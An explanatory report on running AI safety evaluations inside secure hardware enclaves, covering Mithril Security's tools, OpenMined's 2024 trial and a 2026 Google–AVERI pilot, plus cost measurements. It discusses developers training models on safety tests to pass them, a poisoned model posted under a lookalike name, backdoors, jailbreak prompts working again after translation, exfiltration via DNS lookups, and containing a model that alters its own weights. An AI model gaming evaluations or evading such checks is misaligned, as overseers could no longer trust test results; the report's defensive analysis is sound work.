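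They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", leaving out the "h" in EleutherAI, the real group's name. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it did not belong to EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the false information.

The demonstration shows that a good score doesn't identify a model, because an altered copy can get the same score. Comparing hashes of the weights would have revealed the alteration, but a customer who uses a model through an API never receives the weights.

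### BlindAI and BlindLlama

The company's first product, BlindAI, dates from 2022. It ran a model in an enclave on an Intel processor with SGX, which is older than TDX and protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Users uploaded and queried models through a small client program on their own computers. Millet concedes in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that SGX works only on ordinary processors, which made BlindAI impractical for large language models.

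In 2023, the company therefore began work on BlindLlama, which runs models on GPUs. Millet writes that no Nvidia GPU with a confidential mode was available at the time, so the company used a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) instead. A TPM is a security chip, found in most servers, that records hashes of the software as the machine starts and signs them. In a cloud, the operator usually provides a virtual version of the chip.

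Mithril Security's *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023) explains how to set up the second version on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an Nvidia A100 and either GPT-2 or the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The developer prepares two disks. One holds a small operating system without remote login, and the other holds the weights, the program that runs the model, and some of the network rules. These rules let prompts in and only the model's answers out. Before sending a prompt, the user's client compares the signed hashes of both disks with the expected values and disconnects if they differ.

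Mithril Security's *Confidential and trustable AI solutions*, the documentation for its chat assistant, claims that "not even our admins can access user data". That may be true of Mithril Security's own staff. But the second version of BlindLlama relied on the *hypervisor*, the cloud operator's software that keeps virtual machines apart, whereas a true enclave relies on memory encryption by the chip. Microsoft, as the cloud operator, could in principle have read the prompts, so the A100 version was not an enclave in the strict sense, although Mithril Security called it one.

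### Quarkslab's audit of BlindAI

Mithril Security commissioned the security firm Quarkslab to audit BlindAI. Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023) reviewed the known attacks on SGX, worked out which threats mattered for BlindAI, and tested its server software. The audit took 40 days, according to Mithril Security's *BlindAI Passes an Independent Security Audit by Quarkslab*.

The auditors reported eight findings, none of them critical or exploitable. They rated one as a low-severity vulnerability: the server could not move models to disk when its memory filled up, so an attacker could make it unavailable by uploading several models. The other seven were weaknesses they listed for information only. For example, the server depended on poorly maintained software libraries, some errors could crash it, and it sent zero instead of a fresh random number when it requested a signed report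 from Intel's software.

Mithril Security (2023) replied that BlindAI was still in beta and that it put confidentiality and integrity ahead of availability. Those priorities suit a secret test, because a leak would ruin the test while a crash would only delay it. The company also pointed out that no data remains after the enclave shuts down, and it wanted to keep it that way if it later added disk storage.

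A year later, Millet wrote that Quarkslab "found no vulnerabilities", although it had found one of low severity. More importantly, the audit did not cover the client. Goudarzi and colleagues recommended strengthening the client because attackers could easily use it as a way in. An evaluator would have to send its secret questions through a similar program. The audit also did not cover BlindLlama, which had a different design and ran on different hardware. The company has since stopped maintaining BlindAI.

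### AICert

Mithril Security built its next two tools with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. AICert produces a certificate that ties a model's weights to the code and data used in *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) describes the procedure:

1. The developer specifies the model, the dataset and the training settings, with the exact version of the model and the dataset.
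2. AICert starts a virtual machine on Azure, and a TPM records hashes of its software.
3. The machine downloads the model and the data. During the training itself, the training program has no connection to the outside.
4. The developer receives the new weights and a signed certificate that links them to the inputs.

Such a certificate could help detect contamination. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) argues that auditors need a complete list of a model's training data because a developer might train on a safety test in order to pass it. With AICert, an evaluator could search the certified dataset for its test questions. But the certificate covers only fine-tuning, so the questions could still have been in the data used to train the original model. AICert also required the data to be publicly available online, which excludes most commercial training data. The company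 hoped to add support for confidential data within a year.

The same article claims that AICert lets a verifier confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. But it also says that the project did not address how to detect poisoned models or datasets. The second statement is more accurate, because a hash identifies a dataset without showing that it is harmless.

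Millet announced the first full version in *AICert v1.0* in 2024 but still called it a proof of concept. No third party had audited it, and its robustness was untested. The code came with a warning not to use it in production, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats that warning as of August 2025.

### AIGovTool

Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute developed AIGovTool in the second half of 2023. It lets a company lease a model to customers, who can run the model on their own machines but cannot copy its weights. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a demonstration with COVIDNet, a medical image model, in an SGX enclave on a third-generation Intel Xeon processor.

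The enclave starts without a model and receives the encrypted weights from the owner's server after attestation. Before each answer, the enclave checks with that server that the customer has queries left. If the owner switches the server off, the enclave stops answering queries.

An evaluator could use a similar arrangement to run a developer's secret model on its own hardware. The limit on queries would make it harder for the evaluator to copy the model by collecting a huge number of its answers. However, AIGovTool never got beyond a proof of concept and did not support GPUs. Millet announced that GPU support would arrive at the end of 2024 and that joint ownership of a model by several parties would follow.

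### The proposal for secret tests

Millet's *How to Prevent Cheating in AI Tests* aims to stop developers from training a model on the test or putting a different model into use afterward. He considers training on the test especially tempting for safety tests, because making a model safer in general is difficult but training it to refuse a list of known prompts is easy. As evidence, he says that many prompts that once got around models' safeguards no longer work, but work again after a translation or a few random changes. This is suggestive at best, because a developer that trained its model in good faith to refuse such prompts might get the same result if the training did not carry over to new wordings.

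The proposed test has four steps:

1. The developer uploads its weights to a secure environment.
2. The auditor sends the test questions, which the developer cannot read. The auditor has no direct access to the weights.
3. The auditor evaluates the answers and issues a certificate that the model has met the required standard.
4. The developer shows the certificate to its users, who can check that they are using the tested model.

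Millet planned to build this "in the coming months" from BlindLlama and AICert. BlindLlama could already hide prompts from whoever operated the model, and AICert could already sign a statement about a particular set of weights and their training data. The company would have had to replace the training data in that statement with a test result.

But BlindLlama would have needed changes before it could protect two parties from each other. Its second disk held both the weights and the program, and one hash covered everything on it. If the model was open-weight, like Llama 2, an evaluator could try to rebuild the disk and compare the hash. An evaluator without the weights of a secret model could not rebuild the disk, so it could not rule out that the developer had added code to save the questions. The operating system's network rules would have blocked most ways of sending the questions out,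 but they permitted DNS lookups, the requests that translate website names into addresses. A hostile program can hide text in these requests. The developer would at least have had to put the weights on a separate disk, so that the evaluator could check the program without them.

The article is also unclear about who certifies the score. In one passage, the enclave produces a certificate that ties the weights to the test results, but in the description of the procedure, the auditor grades the answers and issues the certificate. If the auditor grades outside the enclave, the hardware can confirm which model answered, but not that the score is correct. Millet does not discuss grading inside the enclave, or whether the auditor should commit to its questions in advance.

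The last step requires users to know the hash of the model answering them, as well as having a certificate. Millet writes that any change to the model would invalidate the certificate, but users can't detect a change without that hash. The developer would therefore also have to serve its customers from an enclave, or from another system that reports the hash reliably. BlindLlama was designed for that kind of service, but the article doesn't estimate the cost of running it for a widely used model, or the cost of the test itself.

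### Whether the company built it

The combined test system has no known public release, and no measurements of its speed, cost or security have been published. The instructions for BlindLlama's second version still called it a prototype in April 2025 and did not mention tests. According to an index of Mithril Security's public code, BlindLlama's second version was last changed in March 2025, AICert in June 2024 and AIGovTool in November 2023. The company's home page, *Bringing Transparency and Privacy in AI*, still advertised BlindLlama and AICert in August 2026, but no product for testing models. The front page of its blog did not announce one in September 2025 either, but this is weak evidence because that page did not list the original proposal.

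The company may have built something for a private customer, but it was probably working on other things. Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, reports that Huynh announced in early 2024 that the company would shift its resources to LaVague, a set of tools for building AI agents that operate websites. According to two unnamed sources, H Company, another Paris start-up, bought Mithril Security in the second half of that year. Huynh and part of his team joined H Company, and he has since left. Neither he nor H Company replied to Sifted's questions, and Sifted's report does not cover the plan for secret tests.

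## What happened when organisations tried it with secure hardware?

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has taken part in two trials of double-blind evaluation in an enclave. The first, in 2024, used a public model and a public dataset in place of secret ones. In the second, which Google announced on 27 August 2026, two outside evaluators tested one of Google's proprietary models on prompts they kept secret from Google. The evaluators got answers from the model without seeing its weights, but the participants published no score and acknowledge that parts of the protection depended on trusting Google.

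### The 2024 trial

OpenMined ran the first trial with staff from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open-weight model, in place of one of its own. The Institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a confidential test. The organisers wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation involving files that neither would show the other, not whether the enclave was secure.

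Each organisation set up a small cluster of servers running a *Datasite*, part of OpenMined's PySyft software that stores secret files and controls what other people can do with them. The enclave ran separately on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a machine with an AMD SEV-SNP processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The organisations had to change their firewall rules before the three systems could exchange data.

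Each side then uploaded its real files together with a *mock* version, which had the same format but invented contents, such as made-up questions for a biology test. A researcher from either organisation could use the mocks to write and try out the code for the evaluation. The researcher then submitted the code with rules on which files it could use, when it could run and who would receive the output. Both organisations read and approved all the code. The Datasites then sent the real files to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the model, sent the results to the researcher who had started the test, deleted what was left and shut down.

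With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent transferring the files, running the model and delivering the results. Neither figure is good evidence of how long a real test would take, because the computer had only five rows to process and the people on the call had no real secrets to protect. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also listed the time each organisation needed to gather its approvals as one of their measures, but they report times only for the call.

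The trial also exposed several problems that the organisers would have to solve before using real secrets:

- The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless only because GPT-2 is public.
- A large model needs many GPUs, and the timing of the messages between them could reveal something about the model even if the messages are encrypted. Security researchers call this kind of leak a *side channel*.
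- Nobody had worked out how to schedule a large test on a cluster of enclaves, or how the two sides would divide the cost.
- Participants had to deal with a lot of technical detail. They wanted something simpler, like the padlock icon in a web browser, which tells users that a connection is secure without showing them the certificates behind it.

Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the hardware's signed reports, and Microsoft also owned the machine. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues point out that anyone could run such a service, but the parties have to trust whoever does.

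In a later post, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined concedes that the 2024 trial missed its main goal because neither side had trusted the system with anything confidential.

### The 2026 pilot

Google supplied the model and the cloud for the second trial, and OpenMined again supplied the software. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who previously worked at OpenAI. AVERI used prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own prompts.

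AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how models respond to requests for harmful content. According to MLCommons, the benchmark has over 24,000 test prompts in twelve categories, and 1,200 practice prompts are public. The pilot used prompts from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Trask and colleagues write that these prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

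The companies that wrote the prompts worked under strict confidentiality agreements. MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within its own working groups, which wrote the criteria for judging answers and included representatives of AVERI.

It is unclear which version of AILuminate AVERI used. Trask and colleagues refer to the prompts as version 1.0 and the grading criteria as version 1.4, without explaining the difference. Both numbers could be right if AVERI applied newer criteria to older prompts.

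In the second test, the Singapore institute used prompts designed to elicit harmful content in Singapore's context, but the number of prompts and who graded the answers were not reported.

The enclave in AVERI's test was a virtual machine on Google Cloud with an Intel TDX processor and a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. It ran Confidential Space, Google's system for computing on confidential data, along with Nvidia's attestation software, PySyft and Google's libraries for running Gemini models. Google's program for serving the model also ran inside the enclave and exchanged data with the other software through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network.

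### The seven steps

Trask and colleagues set out the following procedure for a double-blind test with PySyft:

1. *Prepare the files.* The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and any code for the test.
2. *Start the enclave.* One party rents the machine and pays for it.
3. *Check the software.* Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
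4. *Exchange mock files.* This step is optional. If the model has a standard interface, the developer can just tell the evaluator which one it is.
5. *Upload the real files and code.* Each party can black out parts of its code.
6. *Review the other side's code.* Each party reads the visible parts and receives a signed confirmation that the hidden parts call only permitted functions. It then decides whether to approve the code.
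7. *Run the test.* Once both parties have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever of them they have chosen.

The main addition since 2024 is the check on hidden code, which would let a developer keep its architecture secret. Each party also uploads its files directly to the enclave in this procedure.

The parties control PySyft from a programming environment on their own side, and Trask and colleagues give Google Colab as an example. Colab normally runs on Google's servers, where prompts would be readable before encryption, so it would be a poor choice for an evaluator that wants to hide them from Google. AVERI encrypted its own prompts, but there is no information about which computer it used.

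### What each side could see

The participants' accounts give the following picture of AVERI's test:

| | AVERI | Google | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Model's answers | Yes | No | No |
| Model's weights | No | Yes | No |
| Google's code for running the model | In part | Yes | No |
| Result of the test | Yes | In a confidential report | No |

AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded them. In the general design, the enclave grades the answers and sends the evaluator only overall results. Grading the answers itself let AVERI avoid putting secret grading code in the enclave, and its staff could judge answers that an automatic grader might misread. Google didn't receive the answers, so it could not use them to work out the questions.

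But the hardware could not verify grades given outside the enclave. AVERI itself had no reason to worry, because it trusted its own staff.

AILuminate also has its own grading system, which combines several language models trained to judge safety. MLCommons used it for public reports on 13 AI systems. If AVERI's staff graded by hand, the results may not be directly comparable with those reports.

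After the test, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with a qualitative assessment and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's account of the pilot. A report like this can reveal secret prompts, for example by quoting an answer that repeats the prompt. The enclave cannot prevent this, so the evaluator has to decide how much detail to include.

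### Where the pilot fell short of the design

The biggest gap was in the code that ran the model. Google would have had to rebuild Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from functions in open-source libraries to follow the rule for hidden code, and the project's engineers decided that this would take too much work. Some of Google's proprietary functions therefore remained, and AVERI went ahead knowing that, as Trask and colleagues write, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted".

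The gap matters because a model has to process its prompts in readable form, even inside an enclave. If one of the uninspected functions had sent data over the network, Google could have received AVERI's prompts. The signed hash would not have revealed this, since AVERI could not tell what all of the code behind the hash did. Network restrictions elsewhere in the software might still have blocked the transfer, but Trask and colleagues do not describe those that applied to Google's code.

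Isaac and colleagues, who work at Google, state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is true only if the code that AVERI could not inspect did nothing with the prompts except answer them. Nothing suggests that Google tried to obtain the prompts, and cheating in a small safety test with four partners would have been a considerable risk. But the enclave was meant to spare AVERI from relying on such reasoning.

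Another weakness was that AVERI could not confirm for itself that the operating system in the enclave came from the published source code. The source code of Confidential Space is open, Google publishes the hashes that users should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so an evaluator that compiles the same source code gets a different hash.

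In the pilot, AVERI also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, although the design lets each party check the chip's signature itself without trusting a central service. AVERI's evidence that the enclave was genuine therefore depended partly on Google, which is awkward because the prompts are supposed to be safe from Google.

Even with these gaps, the pilot probably protected the prompts better than an ordinary API would have. The enclave's memory was encrypted, and AVERI could read at least some of the code that handled its prompts. This made an accidental leak less likely, although commercial software often contains logging functions, and the uninspected code might have included some. The protection against deliberate cheating by Google was weaker than suggested by the term "cryptographic guarantees", which Trask and colleagues use several times.

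They plan to return to all three weaknesses. They also want to run tests on clusters of H100 and newer B200 GPUs with encrypted connections, because the largest models do not fit on one GPU. On a cluster, the side channels that worried the organisers in 2024 would become a practical problem. The pilot avoided this by using a single GPU.

They also suggest, more speculatively, that an enclave could help contain a very capable model during a cybersecurity test. They argue that if the model altered its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. This seems too optimistic for the attestation they describe, because the chip hashes the software as it loads. If the model changed a program in memory later, the chip would still report the original hash. Another program would have to keep checking the software throughout the test to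 detect the change.

### What the participants did not publish

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the pilot's "methodology and findings", but the report contains no findings about how safely the model behaved. Trask and colleagues do not give the number of prompts AVERI ran or the share of answers that broke the rules.

They also give no running time. Their figure for the enclave's computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia article about the H100, not from a measurement of the pilot. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had quoted the same figure in 2024 without measuring it. The pilot also has no figure equivalent to the 28 minutes from the first trial, although the participants consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

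Another missing detail is whether AVERI tested the model with its reasoning switched on. Users can switch it on or off, as Kilpatrick and Gleicher (2025) explain in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available*. A model may respond differently to a harmful request if it reasons first, so anyone repeating the test would need to know which setting AVERI used.

The participants do not report any attempt to break the protection, such as asking a security team to extract the prompts or the weights. Such an attempt might have shown how much the uninspected code mattered. The claim that both stayed secret therefore rests on the system's design and the conduct of the people involved.

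### Was it the first?

Isaac and colleagues call the pilot "the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier class AI model". Trask and colleagues are more cautious in their abstract, where they say they believe nobody had previously used enclaves to protect both one organisation's frontier-class model and another's private benchmark.

Earlier projects had done parts of this. The 2024 trial involved two organisations, but its model and data were public. TRUCE ran language models in an enclave the same year, also with published models and tests.

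The closest precedent comes from medicine. MLCommons runs MedPerf, a platform that tests medical AI models on private data that never leaves the institution holding it. Trask and colleagues mention that MedPerf has also evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside Google's Confidential Space. If the owners of the models and of the patient data kept them secret from each other, this was arguably a double-blind evaluation too. OpenMined's claim that every earlier AI evaluation required one side to risk exposing its secret is therefore too strong.

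"Frontier class" is also a generous description of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Kilpatrick and Gleicher introduced it in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, at 10 cents per million input tokens. The model was more than a year old when Google announced the pilot. The theft of its weights would have been a serious loss, but much smaller than the theft of the weights of Google's most capable model. The pilot therefore does not show that Google would put its best model through the same procedure.

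A narrower version of the claim is still plausible. This may well have been the first publicly reported case of a large developer putting a proprietary language model into an enclave so that an outside organisation could test it on prompts the developer had not seen. But the evidence that it was first comes from the participants, and companies may have run similar tests without announcing them.

### Could anyone else check the result?

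To confirm a score from the pilot, an outsider would need the score, commitments to the model and the prompts, and a signed record linking them. The participants have not published a score, and Trask and colleagues do not mention publishing the commitments or a signed record. Even with a signed record, the outsider would have had to rely on Google's attestation service and AVERI's grading.

The pilot therefore gave assurance mainly to the two participants. Google could be fairly confident that the evaluators had not copied its weights. AVERI had good, though incomplete, evidence that Google had not seen its prompts, and it could read the model's answers for itself. This is useful even without a published score, because AVERI may be able to reuse the prompts.

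A journalist would have to decide whether to trust AVERI. MINT Research reports that Brundage, asked who paid for the audit, said AVERI had taken no compensation for it. AVERI refuses money from leading AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. AVERI discloses this benefit, which is modest compared with a fee.

The published accounts are less independent. Of the 30 people who wrote the technical report, 15 list Google as an affiliation, and the rest belong to organisations that took part. OpenMined also thanks Google for funding PySyft in its early years. Outsiders have no independent account to compare with the participants' own. These connections are not evidence that anyone misdescribed the pilot, and the participants have been open about several of its weaknesses.

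MINT Research reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance from 2028 and to publish summaries. Auditors could perhaps use the pilot's method when they need to test a model on confidential prompts. Readers of the summaries would still have to take the auditor's word for the results, unless the auditor also graded the answers inside the enclave and published the signed record.

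## What does a test inside secure hardware cost?

The participants in the 2026 pilot published neither its price nor its running time, so cost estimates must come from other systems. These suggest that the computing is cheap. In a prototype without a GPU, a short test of a small model would take most of a day but cost less than ten dollars. On a confidential GPU, the protection adds from under 1% to more than 60% to the running time, depending largely on the software. The lawyers and engineers who prepare the test probably cost far more than the computing.

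### An enclave without a GPU

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for secret tests and measured what it costs to run. The researchers, who work at the University of Cambridge, designed three protocols, each of which starts with a fresh enclave:

1. *Prepare.* This step is optional. The developer sends its encrypted model to the enclave, which rounds the weights so that a smaller machine can run the model. The enclave returns the rounded model and publishes a signed statement with the hashes of both versions.
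2. *Audit.* The developer sends its model, and the evaluator sends its questions and grading code. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps them from tampering with the rest of its software. It releases one overall result and adds a signed statement to a public log.
3. *Use.* A customer sends an encrypted question to an enclave holding the model. The enclave checks the model's hash against the log, then returns the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

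According to the paper's text, the signed statement from the audit covers the model, the test and the score, but the published pseudocode leaves the score out of the signed data. Anyone who builds the system from the pseudocode would have to add it. The first protocol is meant to let a developer deploy the full model after a test of the rounded one, but the signed statement shows only that the rounded model was made from the full one, not that the two behave alike.

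Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud service that cannot use a GPU. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with its weights cut to 4 bits each to save memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions; XSum, which asks for summaries; and ToxicChat, which contains user messages, including attempts to provoke toxic replies. The researchers then repeated the tests on ordinary processors and on an Nvidia L40S GPU, which ran the model with 16-bit weights.

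| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
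| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary four-core processor, although it is only 10% slower. Most of the extra cost is rent, because the enclave uses four cores of an eight-core machine and the user has to pay for all eight.

Schnabl and colleagues conclude that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that is the ratio for the ordinary four-core processor ($2.61 / $0.12). The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 / $0.12).

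Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and takes 150 tokens for each, or 150,000 in total. In the enclave, it would need

150,000 / 1.84 = 81,522 s, or about 22.6 hours, and cost 1.5 × $5.80 = $8.70.

On the GPU, without any protection, it would need

150,000 / 202 = 743 s, or about 12.4 minutes, and cost 1.5 × $0.12 = $0.18.

Copying the model into the enclave adds at most two minutes. An evaluator could easily accept this price and delay for a small set of handwritten questions, but a test with long reasoning would be impractical. If each of the 1,000 answers took 16,384 tokens, the test would take the enclave 103 days. Solberg's Sable would need far less time to *prove* answers of that length from a model four times as large.

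The rounded model also scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model. Much of this gap came from answers in the wrong format. Of the answers the grading program could read, the model in the enclave got 57.4% right. Chance also affects the scores, because a language model's output is partly random. The three processor runs used the same rounded model, but their scores differed by up to four points, or 20 questions out of 500.

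### What confidential GPUs changed

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a confidential GPU might reduce the overhead to about five times the cost of an ordinary one. The overheads measured on such GPUs are much smaller, but they vary. For the 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues merely quoted Nvidia's figure of less than 5%.

The GPU itself calculates at full speed in confidential mode. It loses time when it communicates with the processor. To produce each token, the processor sends the GPU a series of instructions to start small programs called *kernels*, and in confidential mode the chips encrypt this traffic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a study by the vendor Confidential.ai, reports that one instruction took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. The extra time for each step, in which the model adds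 one token to every answer it is working on, is therefore roughly

extra time = number of instructions × 12 microseconds.

In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model answered eight questions at a time using vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Each step took about 185 instructions, so the formula predicts 2.2 milliseconds of extra time. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole series of instructions and starting it with a single one. In a simplified imitation of a language model, this cut the extra time from 141% to 4%.

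The delay occurs once per step, however many questions the GPU is working on. It should therefore matter less in large batches, which suit a test because the evaluator has all its questions ready. Two studies support this:

- *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports an overhead of 7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an H100, falling to 4.4% as batches and questions grew.
- Schambach and colleagues used an H200, a successor to the H100, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their overhead was far higher, at 62.8% for one question at a time and 35.0% for 64.

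*Mind the Trust Gap*, a Stanford paper by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, reports the opposite pattern on an H100. The overhead rose significantly once the GPU handled 32 or more questions at once. The researchers consider this unimportant because chat services rarely use such large batches, but an evaluator would. Averaged over all batch sizes, the overhead was 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.3% for one with 32 billion.

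*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports the measurements closest to the pilot's conditions. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work at Mozilla, rented the type of machine that Google and its partners used. At a steady rate of requests, they measured an overhead of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They advise operators to reserve 15–25% more capacity. The pilot's real overhead may therefore have been closer to 20% than to 5%, unless Google's serving software handles confidential mode more efficiently.

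| Study | GPU | Model | Questions at once | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion | Various | 4.4–7.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 3 billion | 1–128 | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 32 billion | 1–128 | 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral, 7 billion | 10 new requests per second | 17.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 5 new requests per second | 21.1% |
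| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1–64 | 62.8–35.0% |
| Confidential.ai, standard software | B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Confidential.ai, adapted software | B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1–32 | Under 1% |

These percentages are not all calculated the same way. Wang and colleagues report the extra time needed for the same work, while Confidential.ai reports the lost throughput. A GPU that loses 39% of its throughput needs 64% more time to do the same work.

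The two results from Confidential.ai suggest why the other studies disagree. After each step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the processor. Normally it starts the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode the standard software waits for the copy to finish. Moving the copying to a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest, restores the overlap. The table's comparison is a little unfair, because a larger model takes longer per token, which makes any fixed delay a smaller share of the total. But in another test on one GPU, the same change cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, as fast as without confidential mode. As of June 2026, the main serving programs did not yet include this change.

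Model size alone doesn't predict overhead well. Biderman and colleagues saw almost no overhead with their largest model, whereas Wang and colleagues saw more with the larger of their two, Qwen3-30B-A3B. One possible reason is that Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so the GPU has little work to do between instructions.

None of this adds much to the cost of a small test. If a confidential GPU had the speed and price of the L40S, an overhead of 60% would add about seven minutes and eleven cents to the 150,000-token test. Checking the hardware's signed reports adds about 1.2 seconds in Schambach and colleagues' system and 2 to 6 seconds in Biderman and colleagues' system.

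Processor enclaves do not always add as much overhead as the Cambridge prototype did. *Confidential LLM Inference* also tested recent Intel processors with built-in circuits for matrix multiplication, where an enclave added only 4–10% to the time needed to run Llama 2. The factor of 48 therefore reflects the four cores rented from Amazon and the software on them more than enclaves in general. When the model handled few questions at once, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the processor. At 128 questions at once, the prices were equal. But the processors performed poorly with a model of 70 billion parameters, which did not fit into the memory attached to one chip and had to be spread over two.

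### Models that need many GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, and H100s do not encrypt the fast links between GPUs. In confidential mode, data moving between GPUs therefore has to go through the CPUs. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, transfers between confidential machines with one H100 each are limited to 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without protection.

Nvidia's newer B200 encrypts the links between GPUs. Confidential.ai tested a machine with eight B200s on MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters per token. With questions of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. The GPUs have to combine their partial results after every layer, so splitting the model among fewer of them leaves less data to encrypt. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the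 speed of eight.

The overhead depends strongly on the length of the answers. With the same questions and eight GPUs, it changed as follows:

| Tokens per answer | Lost throughput |
|---|---|
| 256 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 1.1% |

The GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading a question because they process all its tokens together. When they write, they handle one token per answer at a time, and the encryption causes little delay. A multiple-choice test with one-token answers would therefore probably lose at least 14% of its speed, while a test with long reasoning would lose very little. Each figure comes from a single run and could be off by about two points. When the researchers repeated the test with 2,048-token answers five times in each of two sessions, they measured losses of 3.6% and 2.8%.

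One such machine can hold a model with a trillion parameters if each parameter takes up one byte. Its eight B200s have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or about 1,460 in total. The model takes up 1,000, which leaves some room for the questions in progress. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 2,000 gigabytes and wouldn't fit. Trask and colleagues note that leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and will need clusters of confidential machines.

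Connecting such machines is still a problem. In ordinary clusters, a GPU can exchange data directly with the network card. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends and the slow encrypted channel between processor and GPU. A new hardware standard, TDISP, would let the GPU and the network card join the protected area and communicate directly, but the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available for this system in June 2026. Confidential.ai did not measure models spread over several machines.

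### Proprietary code and tests that use tools

The developers of the largest models usually run them with their own software, tuned for ordinary GPUs. Confidential mode takes away some features that this software may rely on. For example, a GPU can no longer send the same data to several others in one operation, and the timers that programs use to find the fastest kernel become unreliable. A developer that moves its software into an enclave unchanged may therefore lose much more speed than the best measurements suggest.

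It may also have to rewrite the software so that the evaluator can trust the hidden parts. Google's engineers judged this too much work for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which ran on a single GPU. A model spread over several machines would be harder still, because it has to send data over a network, and the rule for hidden code forbids functions that do this. The two sides would presumably have to allow traffic between the enclaves, block all other traffic, and check that the software enforces this.

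Tests that give the model tools, such as Terminal-Bench, also need more preparation. An evaluator could place a simulated computer inside the enclave, but both sides would have to approve all the software on it.

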